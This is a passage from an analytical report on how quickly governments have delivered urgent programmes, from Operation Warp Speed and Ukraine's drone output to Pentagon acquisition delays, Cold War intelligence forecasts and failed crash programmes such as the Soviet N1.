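The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion by the end of 2021, or about $730 billion a month if spread evenly from March 2020. If having vaccines a month earlier prevented only a tenth of one month's loss, it was worth more than three times what the vaccine contracts cost.

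Warp Speed still missed its delivery targets by a wide margin. In the autumn, officials lowered the 2020 goal to about 40 million doses, enough for 20 million people. By 30 December, the government had distributed about 12 million doses, and clinics had given fewer than 3 million of those. Production was part of the problem. Pfizer had halved its worldwide target for the year to 50 million doses, partly because it had trouble getting raw materials.

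New drugs and vaccines also had to be distributed. In the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had a single customer, the military, which could order its people to use a new drug. Gross and Sampat suggest that distribution was difficult in 2020 because it relied on individual US states and a fragmented health system. Americans had received 200 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine by late April 2021, about four months after the original deadline.

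Warp Speed reached first success six months after its launch in May 2020, initial capability after seven months and large numbers after eleven. Designing the vaccine was by far the quickest part.

### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine had only a small drone industry when Russia invaded in February 2022. Most of its drones are now first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target. The figures for the first three years are approximate because officials have published different totals.

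| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Thousands | Official statements |
| 2023 | Hundreds of thousands | Official statements |
| 2024 | About 2 million | Official statements |
| 2025 | About 4 million | Independent estimate |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million | Independent projection |
| 2026 | 10 million | President Zelensky |

In July 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year, nearly twice the independent figures in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. He also said that production would reach 20 million, and recalled the scepticism that met his first pledge of one million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A month earlier he had presented 10 million as a forecast for the whole of 2026 (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю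 кількість*).

Some of the gap may come from confusing output with capacity. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as the number of drones Ukraine's factories can make. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone this year, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The independent estimate is safer for measuring speed, and even by that estimate, output has more than doubled in two years.

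Ukraine's drone manufacturers learn quickly whether their products work. Many are in direct contact with the units that use them, and when Russia starts jamming a radio frequency, pilots may tell the manufacturer within days. Under a government scheme, units also upload video of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and spend the points on drones from an online market, so manufacturers can see which models soldiers prefer. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) got feedback in a similar but slower way, by sending scientists to the front with new equipment.

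The Liberty ship programme gained experience by repeating one design, whereas Ukraine keeps changing its designs. UA.News reports that the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day, and that nearly 91 per cent of them came from Ukrainian companies. Frequent changes probably waste some of the workers' experience, but a cheaper drone is worth little if the enemy can jam it. Small workshops can also change designs more easily than a shipyard can.

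The industry grew this fast partly because it could buy ready-made parts. Many of the motors, cameras, batteries and circuit boards come from China, whose factories already made them in huge numbers for civilian customers. China has restricted exports of some drones and parts since 2023, and Russia buys from many of the same suppliers. Ukrainian companies now make more of their own parts but often still need Chinese magnets, battery cells and chips. Ukraine has therefore shown how fast a country can assemble drones from imported components, but not how fast it could build the whole industry.

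Money also limits production. Deputy Defence Minister Mstislav Banik told NATO lawmakers that Ukraine could make 20 million drones a year if its allies provided enough funding. The European Union has agreed to a $1.1 billion defence deal centred on drones, and the Pentagon has ordered a small number of drones for its own programme.

### What the fast cases had in common

Gross and Sampat argue in *The World War II crisis innovation model* (2023) that governments wanting to copy the wartime research effort usually model theirs on the Manhattan Project and overlook the rest of OSRD's work. OSRD ran thousands of contracts and spent $536 million, less than a third of what the bomb cost. It chose problems by military need and gave them to the institutions most likely to solve them quickly. Contractors usually started on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. The agency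 also helped arrange manufacturing and field trials, which ordinary research agencies tend to leave to others.

In all four production cases, a government was the main buyer and had promised to pay before the goods existed. Such a promise matters most when a factory would be worthless without the order, but it can be too narrow. Gross and Sampat point out that Warp Speed made its purchase agreements with particular companies, so officials had to guess which ones would succeed. An open offer to buy any vaccine that worked would have avoided the guesswork, but it would not have given a small company money to build a plant.

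Existing industry seems to have mattered just as much. Penicillin production used the skills of citric acid makers, and Ukraine's drones use parts from a consumer industry. Most of the Liberty yards were new, but the steelworks and many of the engine builders already existed. In the First World War, the United States agreed that it faced an emergency and had plenty of money to build a vast new shipyard at Hog Island, near Philadelphia. But construction began in September 1917, and the yard delivered its first ship in December 1918, three weeks after the fighting stopped. The country had a head start in the Second World War because work on *Patrick Henry*, the first Liberty ship, began seven months before Pearl Harbor.

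All four governments also accepted waste that would have embarrassed them in normal times. They paid for cracked hulls, a failed synthetic drug, vaccines that Americans never used and drones that never reached a target. Such losses are easier to defend when people agree there is a crisis, which Gross and Sampat define as a problem that is urgent, high-stakes and often unexpected. A crisis also lets officials avoid normal procedures. Bush admitted that critics were right to call his first research committee "an end run" around established channels, but said that nothing else would have worked as quickly.

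The agreement may cover only part of the problem. In 2020 Congress readily paid for vaccines, but Gross and Sampat found no central body that decided which questions about masks, schools or transmission most needed research. Many teams ran trials of hydroxychloroquine and competed for the same patients.

These conditions would probably do less to speed up production of submarines or modern fighters. A navy can tolerate losing a few badly welded cargo ships, and a brigade expects many of its drones to fail, so their makers can learn from mistakes. A fault in a nuclear submarine could kill the whole crew and take years to correct, and no government orders enough submarines to reach the sixty-fourth quickly.

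## Why do large American programmes take longer now?

The Pentagon's largest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The previous year's average was almost 12 years (Carson, 2026). The July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the costliest weapon programmes, on which the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion.

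Other researchers put the typical time at seven or eight years, and one finds that recent programmes have become faster. Their findings differ mostly because they count different programmes and measure from different starting points.

### What the 12 years measure

GAO measures the time from a programme's start to its initial capability. The start is usually the Pentagon's decision to begin full development, but some programmes officially start earlier.

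The average covers only the 75 of the 104 programmes that are in the Pentagon's formal class of major programmes. A programme usually enters this class if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on its research or more than $4.5 billion on buying the weapon.

| Major programmes | Number | Average time to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already in service | 43 | 11 years |
| Not yet in service, with a published date | 17 | 12 years 5 months, expected |
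| No date, or a secret one | 15 | Not counted |

The 60 programmes with dates average 11.4 years, so the headline figure of 12 years most likely refers to the unfinished ones. GAO also leaves out six programmes that are still setting new dates, most of them after long delays. If those six took 20 years each, the combined average would be 12.2 years. GAO expects its figure to rise because eight other programmes have postponed tests or production reviews without changing their planned dates for entering service.

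The average excludes cancelled programmes. The Army recently ended its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years of development, and the Space Force ended OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. Tate notes that between 1995 and 2009 only about a quarter of the Army's development money went to programmes that delivered anything to soldiers. The military usually still needs the equipment after a programme is cancelled. The Marine Corps began trying to buy a fast amphibious troop carrier in 1995 and, when Tate wrote in 2016, did not expect one before 2025.

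### Has the typical programme slowed down?

Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, studied about 100 programmes and parts of programmes. The median time from start to initial capability had been about eight years since the late 1980s, with no upward trend. Only the programmes that spent the most on procurement had become noticeably slower. These get most of the attention, which may be why people think all programmes have slowed down.

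*Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability* (Antón, 2026) reports that, among 128 major programmes that had reached service, those begun before 2010 took 8.1 years on average and those begun since took 5.1. Antón concludes that efforts to speed up buying have worked, but warns that the recent group has only 24 programmes and may contain simpler weapons.

A bigger problem is that the study leaves out unfinished programmes. Suppose ten programmes begin in 2018, and five take five years while the other five take 12. Antón's data end in April 2025, so they would include only the five quick ones and give an average of five years, although the true average is eight and a half. This affects the older group much less, because nearly all its programmes have had time to finish or be cancelled. A fairer test would include programmes still under way and compare the share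 from each period that reached service within, say, eight years.

Even among finished programmes, GAO's average of 11 years is well above Antón's overall average of 7.6 years. GAO counts only programmes still on the Pentagon's current list and sometimes measures from an earlier starting point, while Antón uses the earliest service date when a programme has several.

*Competing in Time* (2021), a report by William Greenwalt and Dan Patt for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, goes back further than either study, to the 1950s. It found that new ships and aircraft commonly took about five years from concept to first use before Robert McNamara's management reforms of the 1960s, and that the time has grown steadily since. These figures depend on when a concept is dated, which is open to argument. *Nautilus*, for example, took 16 years from idea to delivery. Steady growth also conflicts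 with Tate's finding that the median stayed flat, unless most of the growth came before the late 1980s or in the costliest programmes.

The evidence for a slowdown is therefore good for the most expensive programmes and weak for the typical one.

### Sentinel and Minuteman

The Air Force is replacing its Minuteman III missiles with a new intercontinental missile, Sentinel. Both generations do the same job from underground silos, so their development programmes are unusually comparable.

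| | Minuteman | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | February 1958 | September 2020 |
| First flight | February 1961, after 3 years | Planned for 2027, after 6 to 7 years |
| Initial capability | October 1962, after 4 years 8 months | Planned for the early 2030s, after about 10 years or more |

The Air Force originally planned to have Sentinel in service in 2029, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). Even that schedule allowed almost twice as long as Minuteman took. If the missile enters service by 2032, more than half of the extra time compared with Minuteman will have been planned from the start.

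The rest came from trouble with the programme. Sentinel was first estimated to cost $77.7 billion, but by January 2024 the projected cost was about $160 billion. The law requires a formal review of an overrun that large. In July 2024 the Pentagon decided to continue, put the cost of a revised plan at $140.9 billion and withdrew its approval for full development. The Air Force expects a new approval by the end of December 2026. General Dale White, who runs the programme, promised an official cost estimate by the summer, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* later reported that the estimate was still not ready.

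Construction drove most of Sentinel's extra cost. The Air Force must replace more than 600 facilities in five states (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). Sentinel is larger than Minuteman III, and the Air Force now plans all-new silos, which require a further environmental study and public meetings (Defense Daily, *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month*). It may have to buy land for 120 of them (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Minuteman's builders also started with empty fields, but had the first missile on alert 19 months after they began digging.

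The planned first flight has also become less demanding. A year earlier, the Air Force planned to launch the first missile from a silo in March 2028. It now plans five flights from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027, and a first launch from a silo in the spring of 2030. Engineers stacked a complete missile without live fuel in September 2026, and *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the 2027 date still held. Flying from a pad first lets engineers learn about the missile sooner, but it does not help finish the silos.

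### Artemis and Apollo

NASA's return to the Moon, Artemis, shows a similar gap. In October 2010 Congress ordered NASA to build a large rocket, the Space Launch System, and asked for it by the end of 2016. The rocket first flew in November 2022, 12 years after the order, even though its main engines and the design of its boosters came from the Space Shuttle. The Saturn V first flew six and a half years after President Kennedy's speech.

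In December 2017, President Trump directed NASA to send astronauts back to the Moon. Almost nine years later, none had landed, although Apollo had landed astronauts there in eight years and two months from a much lower starting point.

Lower funding explains much of this difference. NASA's inspector general put the cost of Artemis at about $93 billion through 2025, while spending the same share of the economy as Apollo did would come to around $600 billion today. NASA receives less than half a per cent of federal spending, compared with 4.4 per cent at Apollo's peak.

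### Complexity and software

Weapons do far more than they used to, and much of the difference is software. Tate found that software in the most software-heavy programmes had grown at least a hundredfold in about 30 years. He used a standard model to estimate how long software of a given size should take to write, and the estimates were close to the shortest times taken by recent programmes with that much software. This suggests that software sets a minimum length for some programmes, although the result depends on one plausible choice of settings for the model.

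Extra money may not shorten that minimum much. Tate cites a 1978 model by Lawrence Putnam, in which every software project has a natural length. A team that tries to go faster writes code before it knows what the code needs to do, and then has to rewrite much of it. Costs rise steeply, and a much shorter schedule is impossible.

Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation found a similar limit for space probes. He scored each probe's complexity from its instruments, propulsion and other features, and found that more complex probes consistently took longer to develop. Nearly all the missions that failed, partly or completely, had been developed in less time than he judged was needed for their complexity.

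But Tate's median stayed at eight years while weapons became far more complex. He attributes this to design tools and factories improving about as fast as the weapons became harder to build. Software writing has improved more slowly, which would explain why the programmes with the most software run longest.

Sentinel only partly fits this account. GAO reports that programmers have completed about 18 per cent of Sentinel's code and that officials rate the software as a high risk. But silos and launch centres, which are much older technology, caused most of the cost growth.

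### Unready technology and the five-year route

GAO's main explanation is that programmes start before their technologies are ready. It rates readiness on a nine-point scale and considers most technologies immature below level 7, which means that engineers have shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. More than five years after Sentinel's development began, only four of its 15 critical technologies counted as mature.

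The Pentagon's fast route, called the middle tier of acquisition, offers a partial test of this explanation because it spares programmes many of the ordinary reviews. Greenwalt wrote in Breaking Defense (2021) that the intention was for the armed forces to return to quick prototypes and several competing projects, and to get equipment to soldiers in under five years. The Pentagon now plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its largest programmes through this route.

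Of 40 programmes that entered the route between 2018 and 2025, 18, or 45 per cent, had immature technology. Seven of the eight such programmes still on it have yet to mature theirs. Several have shown how loosely the five-year limit works:

| Programme | What happened |
|---|---|
| New engines for the B-52 bomber | Left the fast route for the ordinary one; 14 years expected from start to initial capability |
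| XM30 infantry vehicle | Entered in 2018, but the five years count from its first spending in 2021 |
| Navy air-launched hypersonic missile | Ended early without delivering a weapon |
| Air Force hypersonic cruise missile | Planned test flights cut from seven to five, with no spare time left |
| F-15EX fighter | Reached full production within five years |

The last row supports GAO's case, because the F-15EX began with mature technology. But it is an updated version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, so the programme was easier in other ways too. Nobody knows how long the other programmes would have taken on the ordinary route.

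The rules also let a programme finish the fast route with a prototype and then move to another route for years of further development. It can therefore meet the five-year limit without giving the armed forces a usable weapon.

GAO recommends that these programmes start only with mature technology, or develop any immature technology separately. This would make schedules more reliable, but it would have ruled out the atomic bomb and Polaris, both of which had top priority and money for alternatives. A programme that starts with unready technology, a single approach and an ordinary budget takes on the risk of a crash programme with few of these protections.

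### Requirements, budgets and suppliers

A programme that fixes its requirements at the start may spend ten years building something its users no longer want. The Army began developing augmented-reality headsets in 2018 and made nearly 10,000 of the first two versions. These headsets did not meet soldiers' needs, and most will go into storage, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

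The Navy ordered six Constellation frigates, worth more than $3.4 billion, before it had finished the basic design. The design stayed unstable, and in November 2025 the Navy cancelled four of the six. Early commitment seems to do the most harm when the requirements are ambitious or the design is unfinished. Fixing a modest requirement early can save time, as it did when the Navy accepted a shorter range for the first Polaris missile.

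Budgeting encourages both mistakes. GAO argues that officials must secure money years ahead, before they understand what a programme will require, and then spend it quickly so that another programme does not get it. A shortage of money in a particular year can instead lengthen a programme. Air Force leaders extended production of a new nuclear cruise missile by a year for this reason, which helped to raise its cost by $347 million. These examples do not show how much budgeting delays programmes overall, and Congress also voted money year by year for Minuteman and Apollo.

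Shortages of workers and parts are easier to document. The latest group of Arleigh Burke destroyers is 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 a year earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. The builders cannot hire enough people at current wages, parts arrive late and the design keeps changing. Eight of the Navy's major shipbuilding programmes are expected to deliver ships late.

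It is harder to show that having fewer companies slows programmes down. Boeing withdrew from the Sentinel competition in 2019, leaving Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. A second company might have given the Air Force a backup missile, as Titan was for Atlas, but it would not have reduced the cost of digging the silos.

### Oversight and urgency

Officials often blame the number of people who must approve a decision. In August 2025 the Pentagon put Sentinel and several other large Air Force programmes under General White, who reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. *Delivering deterrence* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) explains that some problems had previously passed through several organisations in turn. White's authority resembles the authority General Schriever received over Atlas, but it came five years after Sentinel began.

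Removing reviews can save months but, judging by the fast route, it does not make up for technology that is not ready. Tate argues that large amounts of new software would take years to write even with ideal management and no red tape. The frigate programme might well have gone better if somebody had stopped the Navy from starting construction before the design was complete.

Lower urgency, unlike the other causes, explains why governments now accept longer schedules from the beginning. In 1958 the United States had no solid-fuelled intercontinental missile and feared that the Soviet Union was ahead. Today it still has Minuteman III, so a delay to Sentinel means relying on the older missile for longer. Under the time-cost trade-off, avoiding a month of delay is therefore worth much less money than it was in 1958. A government may also have to take people and funds from other programmes to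 give one priority, which delays the others.

The best-supported explanation for why the most expensive programmes take longer is that they require more work, especially in software and construction, and have lower priority than the crash programmes of the Cold War did. Unready technology and unfinished designs add years to these already long schedules. A lack of urgency does not explain all of the delay, since both the Air Force and Congress wanted Sentinel sooner than they will get it.

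### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to put more emphasis on speed when buying weapons. In November the Pentagon issued a strategy that moves decisions from individual programmes to managers of groups of related weapons. Under it, programmes are also to use parts that companies can replace separately, and to adapt their testing to the size and type of the weapon. Congress supported much of this in the defence law for 2026, which encourages the Pentagon to buy more commercial products.

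These reforms have no measured effect on speed yet. GAO describes most programmes as they stood in January 2026, two months after the strategy appeared, so its 12-year average cannot show whether the reforms work. That average will also take years to change, because it includes programmes that began long ago. In July the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation on immature technology, the only new one in the assessment, and GAO lists it as open.

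Staff losses may work against the reforms. Most programmes that GAO questioned reported problems with their acquisition workforce and had not replaced people who left. Officials in charge of military space launches blamed their workforce problems on resignations, early retirements and a hiring freeze. These problems came just as the number of launches was about to rise sharply.

### What the Pentagon still gets quickly

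Tate lists several kinds of weapon that the United States can field quickly. Some already exist and can be bought, like the mine-resistant vehicles it sent to Iraq. Others combine proven parts, like HIMARS, which puts an existing rocket launcher on an Army truck. Others, like the Predator drone, come from an earlier demonstration project that showed the main technology worked.

The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, was more ambitious. The Air Force developed it in secret, ordering it in November 1978 and having it in service by October 1983, less than five years later. Tate attributes this speed to the programme's limited requirements, although secrecy did keep many outsiders away. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and it accepted ordinary or worse performance in most other respects. A drawback of this approach is that an enemy may soon find a way to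 counter the aircraft's one great strength.

Commercial development can also be quick. NASA agreed in August 2006 to help fund SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which first flew in June 2010. SpaceX chose the design and could sell launches to other customers, so it had its own reasons to finish. But the Falcon 9 was developed faster than the Space Launch System partly because it was much smaller and did not have to carry people at first.

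### Are China's programmes faster?

American officials often say that China develops weapons much faster than the United States. This claim is hard to check because China rarely publishes when it commits to a weapon. When China announces that a weapon has entered service, it may also mean something different from what the United States calls initial capability.

China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about six years after its first flight in January 2011. The American F-35 took eight years and seven months, from its first flight in December 2006 to July 2015, when the Marine Corps declared its version ready. But the F-35 came in three versions for several countries, and the first J-20s used engines that China intended to replace. One pair of aircraft is also too little evidence to conclude that Chinese programmes are faster in general.

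The evidence is stronger for construction. The Pentagon believes that in 2022 China finished three new fields with at least 300 missile silos, about two years after the work became visible from space. The US Air Force has not yet built an operational silo for Sentinel. But in the 1960s the United States put 1,000 Minuteman missiles into silos in about six years, which is close to China's recent pace.

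## How wrong have forecasts been, and what do failed crash programmes show?

Governments have to plan for a rival's new weapon long before they can see it. The United States has declassified many of its forecasts from the early Cold War, so historians can check them against what happened. American officials expected the Soviet atomic bomb to take several years longer than it did, and a decade later they greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

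### The Soviet bomb

The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA in 1947, was responsible for forecasting the Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts from document to document. The table also includes some of the public guesses that Gordin collected. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted date of the bomb |
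|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, to Congress | October 1945 | 1951 |
| General Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps late 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| The same office | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| The same office | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 |

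Official US forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test got worse as the analysts did more work. In July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the expected date and mid-1950 as the earliest that was even remotely possible. The test came 14 months later, on 29 August 1949. The analysts' office had repeated the mid-1953 forecast just five days before. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, it did so again about three weeks after the test, just before President Truman announced it.

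The main mistake concerned uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a large programme, so analysts concluded that the programme must be going badly. They trusted these surveys over good evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced three to five tons a year. That much pure calcium had no use except in making uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month.

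One of their calculations was nearly right. In June 1947 they assumed as a worst case that the Soviets had just started a small reactor and would now move as fast as the Manhattan Project had, which gave January 1950 for the first Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946. With that date, the same method would have given July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test.

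Groves made a different mistake. As War on the Rocks recounts, an industrialist told him that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the American gaseous diffusion works without American know-how. In 1948 Groves wrote that they would have needed a decade even with the Manhattan Project's complete blueprints. The Soviet enrichment plants were late, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not need them.

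Gordin adds that most forecasters never defined what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean the time to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still giving the same estimate in 1949.

### The missile gap

American forecasters were more accurate about when the first Soviet intercontinental missiles would be ready. In August 1958 a national intelligence estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, predicted that the first ten would be in service during 1959, and the R-7 entered service in January 1960. It also said that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962, though a footnote described these round numbers as estimates of Soviet industrial capability, not predictions.

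By 1960 the agencies were making real predictions, and they disagreed widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists their forecasts for mid-1961.

| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Revised national estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
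| Usual count today | About 4 |

Forecasts made in 1960 of the Soviet long-range missile force in mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700. The revised estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut this to between 75 and 125. It explained that the force was small because Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome R-7s and wait for a better missile. The earlier forecasters had correctly judged what the Soviet Union could build, but they overestimated how much it would choose to build.

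They had also discounted the lack of evidence. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find launch sites was itself significant, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Satellite photographs proved him right a year later.

The largest forecast came from the Air Force, which would have received most of the money for an American response. But analysts with no such stake also tended to estimate high. CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that they thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defence. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, forecasts in the 1960s erred in the other direction, falling short of the real number of Soviet launchers by about as much as the earlier ones had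 exceeded it.

### Later nuclear projects

Many later forecasts overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but by the end of that decade no more than eight had built one. In late 1992 American newspapers reported a draft intelligence estimate that Iran could have a bomb by 2000, and there is still no known Iranian bomb. In their national estimate of October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

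Researchers disagree about whether forecasts more often underestimate or overestimate nuclear progress. A study described in Good Authority, a political science publication, found that since the 1960s American intelligence had underestimated countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as it had overestimated it. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery found a decades-old pattern of overestimates. Both could be right if agencies tend to miss work already under way but expect too many countries to finish. The direction of the error may also depend on the rival. The US government predicted China's 1964 test almost exactly and announced it a few weeks in advance.

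A single wrong forecast does not prove that the forecaster reasoned badly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and loses. He may have been unlucky. The fair test is whether about 70 per cent of predictions made with that confidence come true. Few of the early Cold War estimates gave percentages, but in December 1947 analysts called it "almost certain" that the Soviets could not produce a bomb before 1951.

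### Why programmes promise early dates

Governments usually underestimate how long their own programmes will take. In June 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb would be ready by early 1944. It took until July 1945, almost twice as long as they had allowed.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) gives several reasons for optimistic forecasts, including the planning fallacy, the habit of imagining the best case for a new project while ignoring how long similar ones took. Lin's example is a plan to shield the continental United States from missiles within three years for $175 billion. President Trump gave the same figures for his Golden Dome system in May 2025.

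Motivated reasoning means demanding less evidence for conclusions one wants to reach than for those one doesn't. For example, an official who wants a laser weapon may take an early hit as proof that it works and blame a later miss on the weather.

Organisational incentives also distort forecasts. The Army, Navy and Air Force compete for the same budget, and a programme manager's main concern is to avoid cancellation. A manager who gives an honest schedule may lose funding to someone who promises more. Lin calls such deliberate distortion "strategic misrepresentation", and notes that outsiders can rarely tell whether a manager believes the promises.

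A record of past delays would help an honest planner, but a manager who understates the schedule on purpose has an incentive to ignore it. Lin recommends independent reviews and phased funding, which would help in both cases. However, phased funding would have delayed the Manhattan Project, whose leaders chose full-scale production a month before the first reactor ran.

Most of Lin's examples are American weapons that never performed as promised. The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic gun, and cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. The Army cancelled Future Combat System, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, after spending at least $19 billion. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved every major problem with the Nike-X missile defence system. A later system based on it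 opened at one site in 1975 and closed within months.

Lin chose technologies that people had oversold, so these cases don't show how often optimism is mistaken. Lin also gives an example of the opposite error. In 1977 government auditors criticised GPS, the satellite navigation system, because its future users had not formally established that they needed it.

### Five programmes that failed

| Programme | Dates | Approximate cost | Result |
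|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | 1939–1945 | 8 million Reichsmarks, or $2 million | No chain reaction |
| American nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | $1 billion | No flight on nuclear power |
| Soviet Moon landing | 1964–1974 | 3.6 billion roubles | Four failed rocket launches |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1983–1993 | Tens of billions of dollars | No weapons deployed |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | 1982–1992 | $400 million | Prototypes that few people used |

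Germany's War Office had a secret nuclear project within months of the discovery of fission, and Ord rates the country's political commitment as moderate from 1939. In June 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial programme. Physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of labour and materials. Their forecast was quite good, since the United States needed about three years from that month with far greater resources. German scientists continued with small reactor experiments but never achieved a chain reaction, so Steury is wrong to say that their leader, Werner Heisenberg, was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

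The American nuclear-powered aircraft programme had the same scientific base as the submarine *Nautilus* and the same rival. A reactor would have let a bomber stay in the air for days, but the crew needed radiation shielding that a submarine could carry easily and that was too heavy for an aircraft. In 1956 engineers ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor on the ground, and a modified bomber made 47 flights carrying a small reactor that did not power it. The Air Force kept changing what it wanted the aircraft to do, and long-range missiles took over much of its intended role. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

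According to the American estimate of 1958, Soviet cosmonauts might fly around the Moon in 1961 or 1962 and land some time after 1965. The Soviet leadership did not approve a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. The country's two leading rocket designers, Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko, disagreed over fuels and would not work together, so Korolev turned to a maker of aircraft engines. The rocket engines it built were small, so his N1 rocket needed 30 in its first stage.

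To save time and money, the Soviet N1 Moon rocket programme never built a stand to test the whole first stage. NASA also flew its Moon rocket complete from the first launch, but it test-fired each first stage on the ground beforehand. All four N1 launches failed between February 1969 and November 1972, and one destroyed its launch pad 17 days before the American Moon landing. The Soviet government stopped work on the N1 in 1974.

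President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983 to protect the United States from Soviet missiles, partly with weapons in space. Its director said the country could do almost anything technically if it decided to. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the goal so desirable "that we can and will find solutions to any problems". The lasers and sensors the system needed were many years from being ready, and the Soviet Union could have responded with more warheads and decoys, probably for less than the defences would have cost. In May 1993, after the Soviet collapse, the Pentagon redirected the programme towards defences against shorter-range missiles.

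Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project to overtake American computer makers with machines that could reason logically from large stores of knowledge. The project ran for its planned ten years and built working parallel computers. But it relied on specialised hardware and a style of programming based on formal logic, and cheaper general-purpose machines improved so fast that hardly anyone needed the project's computers. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

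### How famous successes mislead

People who want a new crash programme rarely mention failed ones. In *The Science of Moonshots*, Mohsin (2026) names Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project as the examples that come to mind first. She contrasts them with Europe's Human Brain Project, which spent ten years and €1 billion without reaching its goal of simulating a brain on a computer. Mohsin attributes the failure to starting without a clear method. But she also notes that the genome project began without a way to read DNA fast enough, and critics attacked it for that. Starting without a method can therefore be judged a fatal flaw only in hindsight, after the project has failed to find one.

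An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose governments begin 100 ambitious programmes and historians write mainly about the quick successes.

| | All programmes | Programmes with well-known histories |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed in 4 years | 20 | 15 |
| Succeed in 12 years | 30 | 3 |
| Fail | 50 | 2 |
| Share that succeed in 4 years | 20% | 75% |
| Average time of those that succeed | 8.8 years | 5.3 years |

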